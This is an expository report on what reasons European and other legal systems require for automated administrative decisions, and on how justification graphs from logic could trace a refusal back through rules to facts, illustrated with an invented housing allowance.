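# Justification graphs and the duty to give reasons for automated administrative decisions

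## What counts as a reason for an administrative decision

Public authorities decide who receives a benefit, how much tax a person owes and who may build where. In most European countries they must give reasons for many of these decisions, and software now makes or prepares a large number of them. A justification graph is one proposed way to produce such reasons. It traces a conclusion, such as "this person has no right to the allowance", back through explicit rules to the facts that make it true.

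The computer scientist Simon Marynissen argued in *Extensions to Justification Theory* (2019) that a correct legal conclusion is often useless without a justification, because the people who rely on it want a guarantee that it complies with the law. Marynissen had in mind software that works out a person's tax or decides on an environmental permit while the user supplies the facts piece by piece. Graphs might provide the justification. Marynissen limited the idea to decisions that leave little room for interpretation, and thought various types of public administration qualify. Whether the idea works depends first on what a public authority owes the person it decides about.

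### The duty to give reasons

The duty to give reasons is a public authority's legal obligation to state the legal and factual basis of a decision. *Begrundelseskrav* (2021), the City of Copenhagen's guidance for its staff, gives awards and refusals of sickness benefit and cash assistance as examples of decisions. The duty does not cover choices about how to process a case or the practical work of running services.

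The duty to give reasons exists partly for the person concerned. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, say its function is to enable the citizen to understand the decision and so to contest it. Suppose a municipality refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. A parent who learns only the outcome cannot tell whether to send a better medical certificate, dispute the municipality's reading of the statute, or give up. Likewise, a court can review the refusal properly only if it knows which rule the municipality applied and to which facts.

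Having to give reasons is also supposed to discipline the authority. According to Københavns Kommune, the purpose is a stronger guarantee that decisions are correct and rest on an objective and sufficient basis. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, suggest that a decision-maker who has to build a convincing justification, and fails to find one, may abandon or amend the outcome. This is plausible, but they argue from legal theory and do not measure how often it happens.

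### Five versions of the duty

Sections 22 to 24 of Denmark's Public Administration Act set out a general duty to give reasons. Under the original text, available in English as Legislationline's *Public Administration Act of Denmark* (1985), a written decision must include grounds unless it is entirely in the person's favour. Someone told of a decision orally has fourteen days to ask for written grounds. The grounds must refer to the relevant rules of law, state the main considerations behind any exercise of discretion and, "if necessary", briefly state the facts that the authority considered most important.

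Germany also has a general duty to give reasons, in section 39 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1976. The German states have their own Acts, but these largely repeat the federal text word for word or refer to it, as the interior ministry notes in *Administrative Procedures Act* (BMI, 1976). The Bavarian version, in Gesetze Bayern's *BayVwVfG*, is typical. The authority must state the essential factual and legal grounds for its decision, and the reasons for a discretionary decision should also show the considerations it started from. An authority need not give reasons when it grants an application and the decision doesn't affect anyone else's rights. Section 39 also exempts some decisions that authorities issue in bulk or with automatic equipment, which is important for decisions made by software.

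On 7 July 1978 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that administrative decisions do not, as a general rule, need reasons. Péquignot's *La motivation des actes administratifs* opens with this ruling. Parliament then passed a statute on 11 July 1979, now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration, that requires reasons for listed categories of decision. Article L. 211-5 of the code, reproduced in Panthéon-Sorbonne's *L'édiction des actes administratifs unilatéraux*, requires the reasons to be in writing and to set out the considerations of law and fact on which the decision is based.

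The United Kingdom still has no general duty to give reasons. Particular statutes impose one in most of the areas where people bring challenges. For example, section 10 of the Tribunals and Inquiries Act 1992 requires listed tribunals to give reasons on request. The courts add a duty where fairness requires it, and the case for reasons is stronger when a decision has more serious effects. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a dispute over planning permission, the Supreme Court held that the content of the duty should not in principle depend on the procedure the authority used to reach its decision.

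Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require the European Union's own institutions to give reasons for their decisions. They must state the considerations of fact and law that determined the decision.

These systems differ mainly on when an authority must give reasons. Their requirements for what the reasons must contain are much more alike, and fairly modest. Danish authorities may describe the facts briefly and German authorities may give only the essential grounds, so the person doesn't receive a complete record of every step in any of these systems.

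### Six requirements

This report summarizes the provisions and the literature on them as six requirements for adequate reasons. No country's courts apply the six as a single test.

1. Legal ground. The authority identifies the rule it applied. Section 24 of the Danish Act requires references to the rules of law, and the French code requires the considerations of law.
2. Facts. The authority states what it took to be true about the case. The Danish, French and German provisions all include this, with the Danish qualification that the statement may be short.
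3. Link. The authority shows how the facts meet, or fail to meet, the conditions in the rule. Guintchev and colleagues include this when they describe the duty as covering the interaction between the legal grounds and the relevant facts.
4. Account of any choice. Where the law left several lawful options open, the authority says why it took this one. Danish and German law both contain an express rule to this effect.
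5. Actual basis. The stated reasons are the ones on which the authority really decided. The German wording concerns the grounds that "moved" the authority, and Danish law requires the reasons to be truthful and to cover the whole decision.
6. Intelligibility. The person can follow the reasons well enough to contest the decision. Guintchev and colleagues derive this from the purpose of giving reasons and from a separate principle of clarity, under which the outcome of a procedure must be comprehensible to an ordinary citizen.

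Some of these have firmer legal footing than others. The text of nearly every provision includes the legal ground and the facts, but not the link between them. The French code, for example, lists considerations of law and considerations of fact side by side and leaves their connection implicit. A refusal that omits the link is hard to contest. If the municipality quotes the statute to the parent and names the child's diagnosis, the parent still does not know why this illness fails to count as "serious, chronic or long-term", as the Danish statute requires. Intelligibility has a narrower legal basis. Guintchev and colleagues, who describe their definitions as simplified working definitions, take the principle of clarity from Spanish administrative law, though they also connect it with Article 41 of the Charter.

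Section 45 of the German Act complicates the actual-basis requirement by letting an authority that gave no reasons supply them later, even while the case is before the administrative courts. Reasons that an official writes months later, during a lawsuit, may well be legally sound, but it is harder to establish whether the authority acted on them at the time. The difficulty is greater when software made the decision and something else writes the reasons.

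### Bound and discretionary decisions

An authority must account for a choice only when it had one. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the authority has established the facts. For example, everyone who reaches a certain age with enough years of contributions receives a retirement pension. The French duty to give reasons covers refusals of such benefits. The list of decisions that need reasons in the Les Carrés Rouge textbook *L'essentiel du droit public* includes refusals of an advantage that is a right for anyone who meets the legal conditions. In a discretionary decision, the law lets the authority choose among several lawful outcomes. A town may, for instance, be free either to let a café put tables on the pavement or to refuse because the street is narrow or the neighbours need sleep.

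The distinction affects what happens when the reasons are defective. Under section 46 of the German Act, nobody can have a decision annulled solely for a procedural or formal error that evidently did not influence the result. An authority can show this lack of influence more easily when the decision is bound. The pension office, for example, would have had to refuse anyway. In the café case, the missing weighing of interests might have changed the decision.

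A bound decision can still require judgement. A Danish parent who meets the conditions for compensation is entitled to it, so the municipality has no discretion about the outcome. But two of the conditions require someone to judge whether the illness is serious, chronic or long-term, and whether care at home by the mother or father is the most expedient arrangement. Marynissen's category of decisions with little room for interpretation is therefore smaller than the category of bound decisions. Guintchev and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They exclude discretionary powers, and they think automated decisions make sense only where numbers or something like them can faithfully describe the citizen's behaviour.

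### Rules that people wrote and models fitted to data

A rule-based system reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules written by people. Guintchev and colleagues use the example of an EU rule for lorry and coach drivers, who may drive at most nine hours a day but may extend this to ten hours up to twice a week. They translate the rule into a formal language as two checks on a list of daily driving times: every entry is at most ten, and at most two entries are greater than nine. A driver who records 10, 8, 10, 9 and 10 hours passes the first check and fails the second. The program can give the reason, that three days exceeded nine hours when the rule allows two, and anyone with the regulation and the list can verify it.

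A learned model is software fitted to data, so its grounds are not written as rules. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) adopt a classification that separates two kinds. Some models learn to predict decisions people made in the past, as automated grading systems do with teachers' marks. Others are built to meet a target their designers chose, such as forecasting where crime will occur, and derive the criteria for it from data. The same classification lists software that applies pre-existing rules to determine welfare eligibility as a rule-based system.

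The Austrian employment agency AMS planned a statistical system that would rate jobseekers' employability to help counsellors choose support measures for them. Deployment stopped in 2020. A jobseeker who asked why she received a low rating could not get the kind of answer the lorry driver gets, because the rating reflects how people with similar records fared in the past. No legal provision makes a person with those characteristics less employable, and the rating alone does not show which legal condition for support she fails to meet.

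### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A legal justification gives reasons showing that the decision is lawful, whereas an account of how the rating came about would be an explanation. Rotolo and Sartor describe a legal justification as an argument that the decision is right on a convincing reconstruction of the facts and the norms. They contrast it with a causal explanation, which identifies the social, political or psychological factors that produced an outcome. Their example is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), in which the US Supreme Court held that the constitution contains no right to abortion. A causal explanation might cite the judges' political position and religious convictions. The majority's justification relied on doctrines about interpreting the constitution and about the division of powers between the states and the federal government. Someone who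 thinks the decision is wrong can still give a fair rational reconstruction of that reasoning.

An explanation can fail to justify a decision in much more ordinary cases too. "The caseworker was behind schedule and refused most applications that afternoon" may accurately explain why the parent was refused, but it gives no ground on which the refusal could be lawful.

Kolářová and Schmude make a parallel distinction from the perspective of the people affected. A descriptive explanation covers how an outcome arose, and they observe that most technical methods for explaining models provide only this, for instance by ranking the inputs that influenced the output. People whose rights or livelihood are at stake also want to know why the outcome is right. Kolářová and Schmude think that without this information, people can hardly judge whether to accept or contest the decision. Their position paper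 takes its evidence about what people want from other researchers' work.

They also use "justification" more broadly than the duty to give reasons requires, defining it as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment. For the Austrian system, they sketch one sheet with arguments for and against the claim that misclassification can harm people, and another that lists the agency's ethical principles. These sheets might help the public judge whether the agency should use such a system at all. But the duty to give reasons requires support for the individual decision, and neither sheet would tell a particular jobseeker why the agency could lawfully refuse her a training course.

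Still, the origin of a decision matters in law, because the reasons given must be the actual ones. Rotolo and Sartor note that legal theorists separate the process of discovery, in which a decision-maker reaches a conclusion through information, intuition and experience, from the public justification that usually follows. They argue that describing discovery cannot replace justification, since much of discovery is unconscious and some of it consists of wrong turns. The law accordingly requires a caseworker to select honestly from what went on, not to describe her brain activity or her training. A legally impeccable argument fails the actual-basis requirement if it played no part in the decision. A complete and accurate technical record of the process can also be inadequate, because it may never connect the facts to a rule.

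How difficult this selection is for software depends on how the system works. Rotolo and Sartor point out that when a system is built on explicit rules, the justification can draw on the inferences that produced the outcome. With an opaque learned model, someone has to construct a separate legal argument that mimics the model's inference, and this also requires legal rules and concepts to argue from. Even if that argument cited the right provision, stated the facts correctly and read clearly, the recipient could not tell from the text whether the model had decided on those grounds.

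## What the law adds when a machine decides

An authority that automates a decision still owes the same reasons as if a caseworker had made it. Legislators and courts have added further rules for automated decisions, mostly through data protection law. Many of these rules depend on how much of the decision a human made, so a person may have less protection when an official signs a refusal on a program's advice than when the program issues it alone.

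### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities will mostly need the last exception, because consent means little when the person depends on the benefit being decided on. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent: a human who can intervene, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide the safeguards, so they vary from country to country.

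Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision from whoever controls the data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much information this requires.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it released suggested that her credit standing was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had broken Article 15. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough to comply, although the agency had disclosed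 nothing more.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

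The Court of Justice held, without adopting the list, that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse the agency from this duty. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If there really were two assessments, one favourable and one not, the agency must also explain the difference.

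The Court of Justice of the European Union did not let trade secrecy defeat the right altogether. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. According to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the GDPR rules out a national provision that excludes access "as a rule" whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austria had such a provision.

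The words "actually applied" bring the judgment close to the requirement that the reasons given be the real ones. But the case concerned a private credit score, and the phone company needed no statutory ground to turn CK away, so the Court had no reason to ask for one. If a benefits office tells a parent that she would have qualified had her income been €200 lower, that is useful to her and might well satisfy Article 15, but the office must still tell her which provision sets the limit. The judgment also affects rule-based systems, because a complete and accurate printout of the rules a program applied may still be inadequate if nobody outside the office could follow it.

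In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), also about credit scoring, the Court had already made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a human sign off on a decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The same reasoning might apply to an employment agency whose counsellors rely heavily on a computed rating, although the holding was about contracts.

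### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more of the decisions that people make with a machine's help. Its Article 86, available in DATUREX's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be based solely on the system's output, so an official's involvement does not remove the right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

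The phrase "main elements" is vague. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, the explanation would have to be nearly as informative as the reasons given for an ordinary administrative decision.

The right also depends on what counts as a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses, which include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits. Recital 12 says that the Act should not cover software that merely executes rules defined solely by people, which would exclude many benefit calculators. Yet the 2026 amendments include expert and knowledge-based systems in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify them. The Act therefore covers some rule-based software,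 and whether it covers a particular program will depend on the program's design.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the classification rules and most duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows Article 86 in Chapter IX, in a section on remedies. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, provisions without a special date have applied since 2 August 2026.

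On its face, Article 86 is already in force. But it refers to high-risk systems, and under the amended dates the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A person refused a benefit today could claim an explanation, and the authority could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

Older systems may remain outside the Act for even longer. It applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, someone whose benefit claim is processed by a system installed in 2025 may have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

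### When an official signs

UK law still distinguishes automated decisions from human ones. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. The authority must inform the person affected about such a decision and let her put her side of the case, ask for a human to step in and challenge the result.

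Article 22C does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when the AI's output materially influenced the result. If an officer sees a high fraud score, reads the file and stops a payment, her reading may count as meaningful involvement. The claimant would then have no rights under Article 22C, even though the officer might never have opened the file without the score. The claimant would have to find a duty to give reasons elsewhere, and Britain has no general one.

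Huq proposes to fill part of the gap with an older duty, which requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The House of Lords applied this duty in 1976 in a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council, which had just come under new political control and wanted to keep its grammar schools. The council had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock concluded that the secretary had not met the duty because he had never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

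Applied to software, the duty would require an official who relies on a system's recommendation to find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, as well as the facts of the case. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it would have to find out. Huq adds, citing a 2019 Court of Appeal decision, that the wider the official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

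Courts enforce this duty only weakly, however. The authority chooses what to investigate and how far, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough (the *Wednesbury* test). Huq's proposal also relies on cases that did not involve software. Even if the courts accept it, *Tameside* concerns what an official must know before deciding and does not require her to share that knowledge with anyone. An officer could study the system's error rates carefully, follow its advice and still send the claimant a letter that does not explain the decision.

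### Rules in France, Italy and Australia

French law imposes disclosure duties on public authorities that use an algorithm to reach a decision, whether or not a human takes part. Maximilien Lanna describes these duties in Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026), a comparative chapter in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* covering eleven legal systems. The decision must state that it is based on algorithmic processing and mention the right to ask for the rules behind that processing. If the person asks, the authority must explain intelligibly how far the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weightings it applied to that person's situation, and what operations it carried out. Public bodies with more than 50 staff must also publish the main rules online. Since July 2020, claimants have been able to ask a court to annul a decision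 that lacks the required notice.

Such an answer would come close to linking the rule to the facts for a benefit calculator whose operations follow the statute. That link is harder to make for a learned model, because its parameters and weightings can be listed exactly without revealing which legal condition the applicant failed.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, set a further limit on 12 June 2018. An authority may not decide solely by an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Lanna quotes the Council's reason in Zußner and Wang's *Case 2* (2026), the companion chapter. The authority needs "control over the algorithmic processing and its evolution" to be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person. This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, because a model that engineers train once,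 test and then freeze does not rewrite its rules while in use. Such a model could still fail the requirement to explain if nobody can say in detail what it did with a particular file. Lanna concludes that machine learning which cannot be explained may only support a human decision.

In Italy, the courts acted first. In judgment no. 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that authorities should in principle be encouraged to automate the sorting of large numbers of applications. It also treated the algorithm as a legal rule in technical form, which people must be able to know and a court must be able to review in full, from how the program was built to the data entered. Judgment no. 8473 of the same year added that the technical formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the "legal rule" behind it. Companies that sell software for public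 decisions can't use confidentiality to block that explanation.

That is the clearest demand in any of these systems for a link between software and law. A rule-based formula can meet it because the formula began as someone's interpretation of a legal rule, so it can be translated back. A learned model may have no such rule to recover. Stefano D'Ancona, who wrote the Italian parts of Zußner and Wang, observes that the courts seem to have found a solution only for rule-based systems. He considers opaque models an unsolved problem, more technological than legal.

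Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and the human decision-maker remains solely responsible. People must also be able to find out how the system works and trace its use. But the statute doesn't specify how the decision-maker should turn a model's output into legal grounds for a refusal.

Australia's reform is more modest. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires privacy policies to describe automated decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, including those in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. These policies describe only the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, so an applicant can't learn from them why she was refused.

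### A denied bonus and a denied licence

In the first hypothetical case that Zußner, Wang and their fellow contributors consider, a restaurant owner called Mrs Ratatouille applies online for a €5,000 bonus for losses during the Covid pandemic. The platform blocks her application and says she is not eligible, without saying which condition she fails to meet. The office then tells her that the block is a formal refusal. All the contributors agree that using an algorithm does not exempt the refusal from court review, though the American contributors doubt whether she has suffered the kind of injury that would let her sue.

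They were also asked whether a learned model would change the answer. Gordon Anthony says it would not in the United Kingdom, because administrative law protects the individual regardless of how the authority decided. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer say the same for Germany. German law has an exemption from the duty to give reasons for decisions made with automatic equipment, but lawyers read it narrowly, and it applies only if the reasons are self-evident or easy to identify. Mrs Ratatouille has no idea why she was refused, so the exemption would not cover her case. The Dutch contributors expect little difference, but note that their courts developed the applicable standard in cases about rule-based software.

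Leonardo Parona, writing on the EU's own institutions, thinks the type of software does matter because it affects what a court can do after the decision. If the program is rule-based, the court can reconstruct which condition the applicant failed, decide whether she was in fact eligible and possibly order payment. That reconstruction may be impossible with a learned model. He does not suggest that an authority using such a model owes fewer reasons.

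For this bonus the difference may be small. If the conditions are precise, a judge can apply them to Mrs Ratatouille's accounts without looking inside the software. A German court would do so and grant the bonus directly if she qualified, and an Austrian court would also decide on its own findings of fact. If the model were opaque, she might have to sue, but she could still get the money. German law permits full automation only where there is no discretion and no room for judgement in applying the legal terms. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer doubt that training a model would be worthwhile for decisions that if-then rules can already handle.

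In the second case, from Zußner and Wang, Ms Tramp asks a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program weighs various factors and gives a negative opinion. The authority refuses the licence as contrary to the public interest, offers no further reason and denies her access to the program. This refusal is harder for a court to review than the decision in the first case, because it is discretionary and a judge can't simply work out the correct answer. Its lawfulness depends on which considerations the authority weighed and how.

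The paper treats the program as having exercised the discretion itself, which would make the refusal unlawful under current German law. If the law did allow this, according to the paper, the authority would have to disclose the program's underlying logic and the factors that determined this decision. Source code would probably not be enough, because neither Ms Tramp nor the court could understand it. An official could not write a plausible account afterwards either, since German law lets an authority supply missing reasons late only if they are the ones it actually had. If the program were too opaque for the authority to give those reasons, the court would order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the program for it.

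Other legal systems differ on whether an authority can give reasons after the decision. Under the orthodox British approach, reasons must come from whoever made the decision, and later evidence may clarify them but not replace them. Anthony thinks a more pragmatic court might let the authority explain afterwards how the program balanced the factors, perhaps with the vendor's help. Chinese courts would treat a human justification written after a purely automated refusal as inadmissible. A Dutch court would probably annul the refusal, but if the authority repaired its reasoning during the case, the court could leave the refusal's effects in place, and Ms Tramp would still have no licence.

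Access to the program is separate from the duty to give reasons. Italian courts classify source code as an administrative document, so Ms Tramp would get it there. In Austria she would not need it, because the authority must make clear which factors led to the refusal. American contributors expect her to learn very little if a private company wrote the program, since American courts have protected vendors' trade secrets even in criminal sentencing.

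These answers are mostly predictions, because courts have seen few administrative decisions made by learned models. In the Estonian forestry cases, for instance, landowners' opponents claimed that AI had approved felling, but the court found that the system only checked notifications against fixed requirements and referred problem cases to an official.

### One standard or two

Most of the contributors would apply the existing standard for human decisions to machines. Anthony puts the argument most simply: a public authority's decision "is either lawful or it is not". The restaurant owner loses the same €5,000 whether the refusal came from a clerk, a rule or a model. A separate standard for machines could also turn out to be weaker. CK might learn only how different data would have changed her score, and a public authority that had to explain no more than that would owe less than a caseworker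 does.

Others accept the existing standard but think it needs supplementing. According to Huq, the administrative lawyer Paul Craig wants the duty to inquire to be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* test is enough and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the test can already meet these concerns. What a rational official needs to know depends on the circumstances, and once she relies substantially on a recommendation, the system's reliability may become central. The court would then expect more inquiry without lowering its threshold for intervening. Huq's reply is persuasive for an authority that never asked about error rates, but less so for one that asked a little and was satisfied too easily, because that authority would probably pass the *Wednesbury*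 test and might fail Craig's.

A second argument for supplements is that important choices are made when the system is designed. D'Ancona cites a 2022 judgment of the Naples administrative court, which held that attention must shift to how the designers chose and combined the parameters. A caseworker's misjudgement affects one file, but a badly chosen parameter affects every applicant, and the reasons for an individual refusal may never mention it. The Dutch Council of State in substance added a supplement in a 2017 case on AERIUS, a program used in environmental permitting. It required the authority to disclose its choices, data and assumptions fully, promptly and on its own initiative, whereas nobody requires a caseworker to publish her assumptions in advance. Defenders of a single standard can still cite the case because, as the Dutch contributors to Zußner and Wang explain, the court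 derived this requirement from the ordinary duty to give proper reasons and needed no special law for machines.

The harder problem is evidence. Human officials also rationalise, and nobody can inspect their thoughts, but a court can question an official, compare her answers with the file and decide whether to believe her. This is a reason for a stricter rule for machines. The ability to question people mattered in an American case in which the defendant, Wakefield, demanded the source code of software that had linked him to a DNA sample. The New York appeal court refused because enough people had taken part in the analysis for the defence to cross-examine them about how the program worked and how they had used it. An earlier ruling in the same litigation left open the possibility that a more autonomous system might require a different answer.

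When a model refuses a licence without an official's involvement, the court has nobody to question about the actual grounds. The Spanish scholar Juli Ponce Solé therefore proposes that judges check that the stated reasons explain the algorithm's influence and that the official did not simply defer to it. The Court of Justice has gone further in one field, electronic surveillance, by requiring a human to re-examine an automated result before the authorities take any measure against the person. Re-examination gives the court an official to question, but she can explain the original refusal only if she can find out what the model relied on. Otherwise, her reasons explain only her own new decision.

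## How a justification graph explains a decision

Justification graphs, which trace a conclusion back through rules to facts, come from logic. Marc Denecker and Danny De Schreye introduced justifications in 1993 to study the meaning of logic programs, which consist of rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Denecker, Gerhard Brewka and Hannes Strass formalised the theory further in 2015. In *Advances in Justification Theory*, Marynissen (2022) proved several results relevant to using the graphs for legal decisions.

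An invented housing allowance shows how the theory works. A resident on a low income gets the allowance unless an exclusion applies. One exclusion covers home owners and another covers students without children. The applicant is a resident and a student. She has a low income, has no children and does not own a home. The authority refuses her application.

### Facts and rules

The theory starts from a set of facts, such as "resident" or "ownsHome". Every fact x has a negation, written ∼x, and negating twice gives back the original fact. A fact can be true, false or unknown. Negation swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. For example, if an authority doesn't know whether the applicant has a child, it also doesn't know whether she has none. The three values are ordered from false (lowest) through unknown to true (highest).

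A defined fact gets its value from the rules, while an open fact gets it from elsewhere, such as the population register or the application form. In the example, "grant" and "excluded" are defined and all other facts are open. A real statute would probably also define low income, by setting a limit and listing what counts as income. The explanation would then have to continue down to those figures.

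A rule has the form x ← A. Here x is a defined fact and A is a set of facts that together are enough for x. A comma means "and", while several rules for the same fact are alternatives. The housing allowance needs three rules:

```
grant    ← resident, lowIncome, ∼excluded
excluded ← ownsHome
excluded ← student, ∼hasChild
```

These cover only the award of the allowance. A refusal is the fact ∼grant, which needs rules of its own, and there is a mechanical way to derive them. Take one fact from the body of every rule for x, negate the facts taken, and make the result a rule for ∼x. Then do the same for every other possible choice. Since "grant" has a single rule with three facts in it, there are three choices:

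```
∼grant ← ∼resident
∼grant ← ∼lowIncome
∼grant ← excluded
```

"Excluded" appears without a negation sign because the two negations cancel. It has two rules of its own, so each choice must take a fact from both of them:

```
∼excluded ← ∼ownsHome, ∼student
∼excluded ← ∼ownsHome, hasChild
```

An applicant avoids exclusion only if neither ground applies, and each derived rule gives one way for that to happen. The procedure, which Marynissen calls complementation, can produce a great many rules. A statute with ten grounds of exclusion and three different conditions for each would yield 3¹⁰, or 59,049, derived rules for not being excluded, so practical software has good reason not to write them all out.

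### The graph and its value

The nodes of a justification graph are facts. To explain a defined fact, the graph has arrows from it to all the facts in the body of one of its rules. The graph for the refusal is small:

```
∼grant → excluded → student
                  → ∼hasChild
```

She gets no allowance because an exclusion applies, and it applies because she is a student and has no child. The arrows show the link between rules and facts, which the statutory texts on reasons mostly leave implicit. The nodes don't include the provisions, so whoever encodes the statute has to label each rule with its provision if the graph is to show the legal ground too.

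A graph is locally complete if it leaves no defined fact unexplained, so every path that ends must end in an open fact. A letter that tells the applicant only that "an exclusion applies" corresponds to a graph that stops at "excluded", and she can't tell whether to dispute her student status or the ownership of a house. The theory gives an unfinished graph the lowest value it could have if completed. One way to complete this graph runs through "ownsHome", which is false for her, so the unfinished graph has the value false even though the refusal is correct.

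To value a complete graph, start at the conclusion and follow the arrows along every possible path. Each such path is a branch, and it either ends in an open fact or goes on forever. A branch evaluation, written B, is the convention that says what each branch b is worth by assigning a fact to it. For branches that end, the evaluations used here simply take the last fact. If I is the assignment of true, false or unknown to the facts of the case, the value of a graph J for a conclusion x is

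```
val(J, x, I) = min I(B(b)), over all branches b of J that start at x
```

A rule applies only if all its conditions are true, so the formula gives a graph the lowest value among its branches. The applicant's graph has one branch ending in "student" and one ending in "∼hasChild". Both facts are true, so the graph is true.

A conclusion may have several graphs, and one good graph is enough. Its supported value is therefore the maximum:

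```
SV(x, I) = max val(J, x, I), over all locally complete graphs J for x
```

There are four graphs for a refusal of the housing allowance. The table gives their values for the applicant as described and for two variations on her case.

| Graph for ∼grant ends in | Childless student | Authority doesn't know if she has a child | Childless student who also owns a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∼resident | false | false | false |
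| ∼lowIncome | false | false | false |
| ownsHome | false | false | true |
| student, ∼hasChild | true | unknown | true |
| Supported value of the refusal | true | unknown | true |

In *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, a survey of explanation methods, Fandinno and Schulz (2018) doubt that these graphs are suitable explanations for the people affected. They treat the theory as a tool for comparing logics, and object that a complete justification is not concise because it covers every fact in the program, including facts irrelevant to the conclusion. This is a fair objection to a graph of the whole case. But Marynissen shows that deleting everything that can't be reached from the conclusion never lowers the conclusion's value in the graph. The applicant's graph then has four nodes, however many other benefits the program handles.

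### When a fact is unknown

Suppose the applicant left the question about children blank. "∼hasChild" is then unknown, and so is the only graph that supported the refusal. The best graph for the allowance is also unknown, because it requires her to be a resident with a low income who owns no home and has a child. Neither decision has enough support, so the authority must ask her.

If she doesn't answer, the authority may be entitled to refuse her for failing to provide evidence. That refusal would rest on a different rule, which the encoding would have to contain. The refusal letter should then cite the missing answer and not claim that she has no child.

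The graphs also show which questions are worth asking. If the authority already knows that she owns a home, the refusal holds whether or not she has a child, so the authority doesn't need to ask about children. The interactive software that Marynissen had in mind would use this notion of relevance to request only information that still matters, so applicants would have shorter forms to fill in. The disadvantage is that a system that stops at the first sufficient ground for refusal can't show whether there were others.

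### Several sufficient grounds

If the authority knows everything and the applicant is a childless student who also owns a home, two graphs support the refusal, and each is enough by itself. The supported value is still true, because a maximum doesn't depend on how many graphs reach it.

A letter that gives only one of the grounds would be correct but could still mislead her. She might go to court with proof that she does have a child, win that point and lose the case over the house. Or she might leave university, apply again and receive a second refusal that the authority could have predicted the first time. The letter might also fail to meet the requirement that the stated reasons be the actual ones. A program might stop at the home ownership rule because it comes first in the code, while the software that writes the letter picks the graph about her studies.

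One graph cannot show the two grounds as alternatives, because it uses a single rule for each defined fact. The encoder could add a rule that combines them:

```
excluded ← ownsHome, student, ∼hasChild
```

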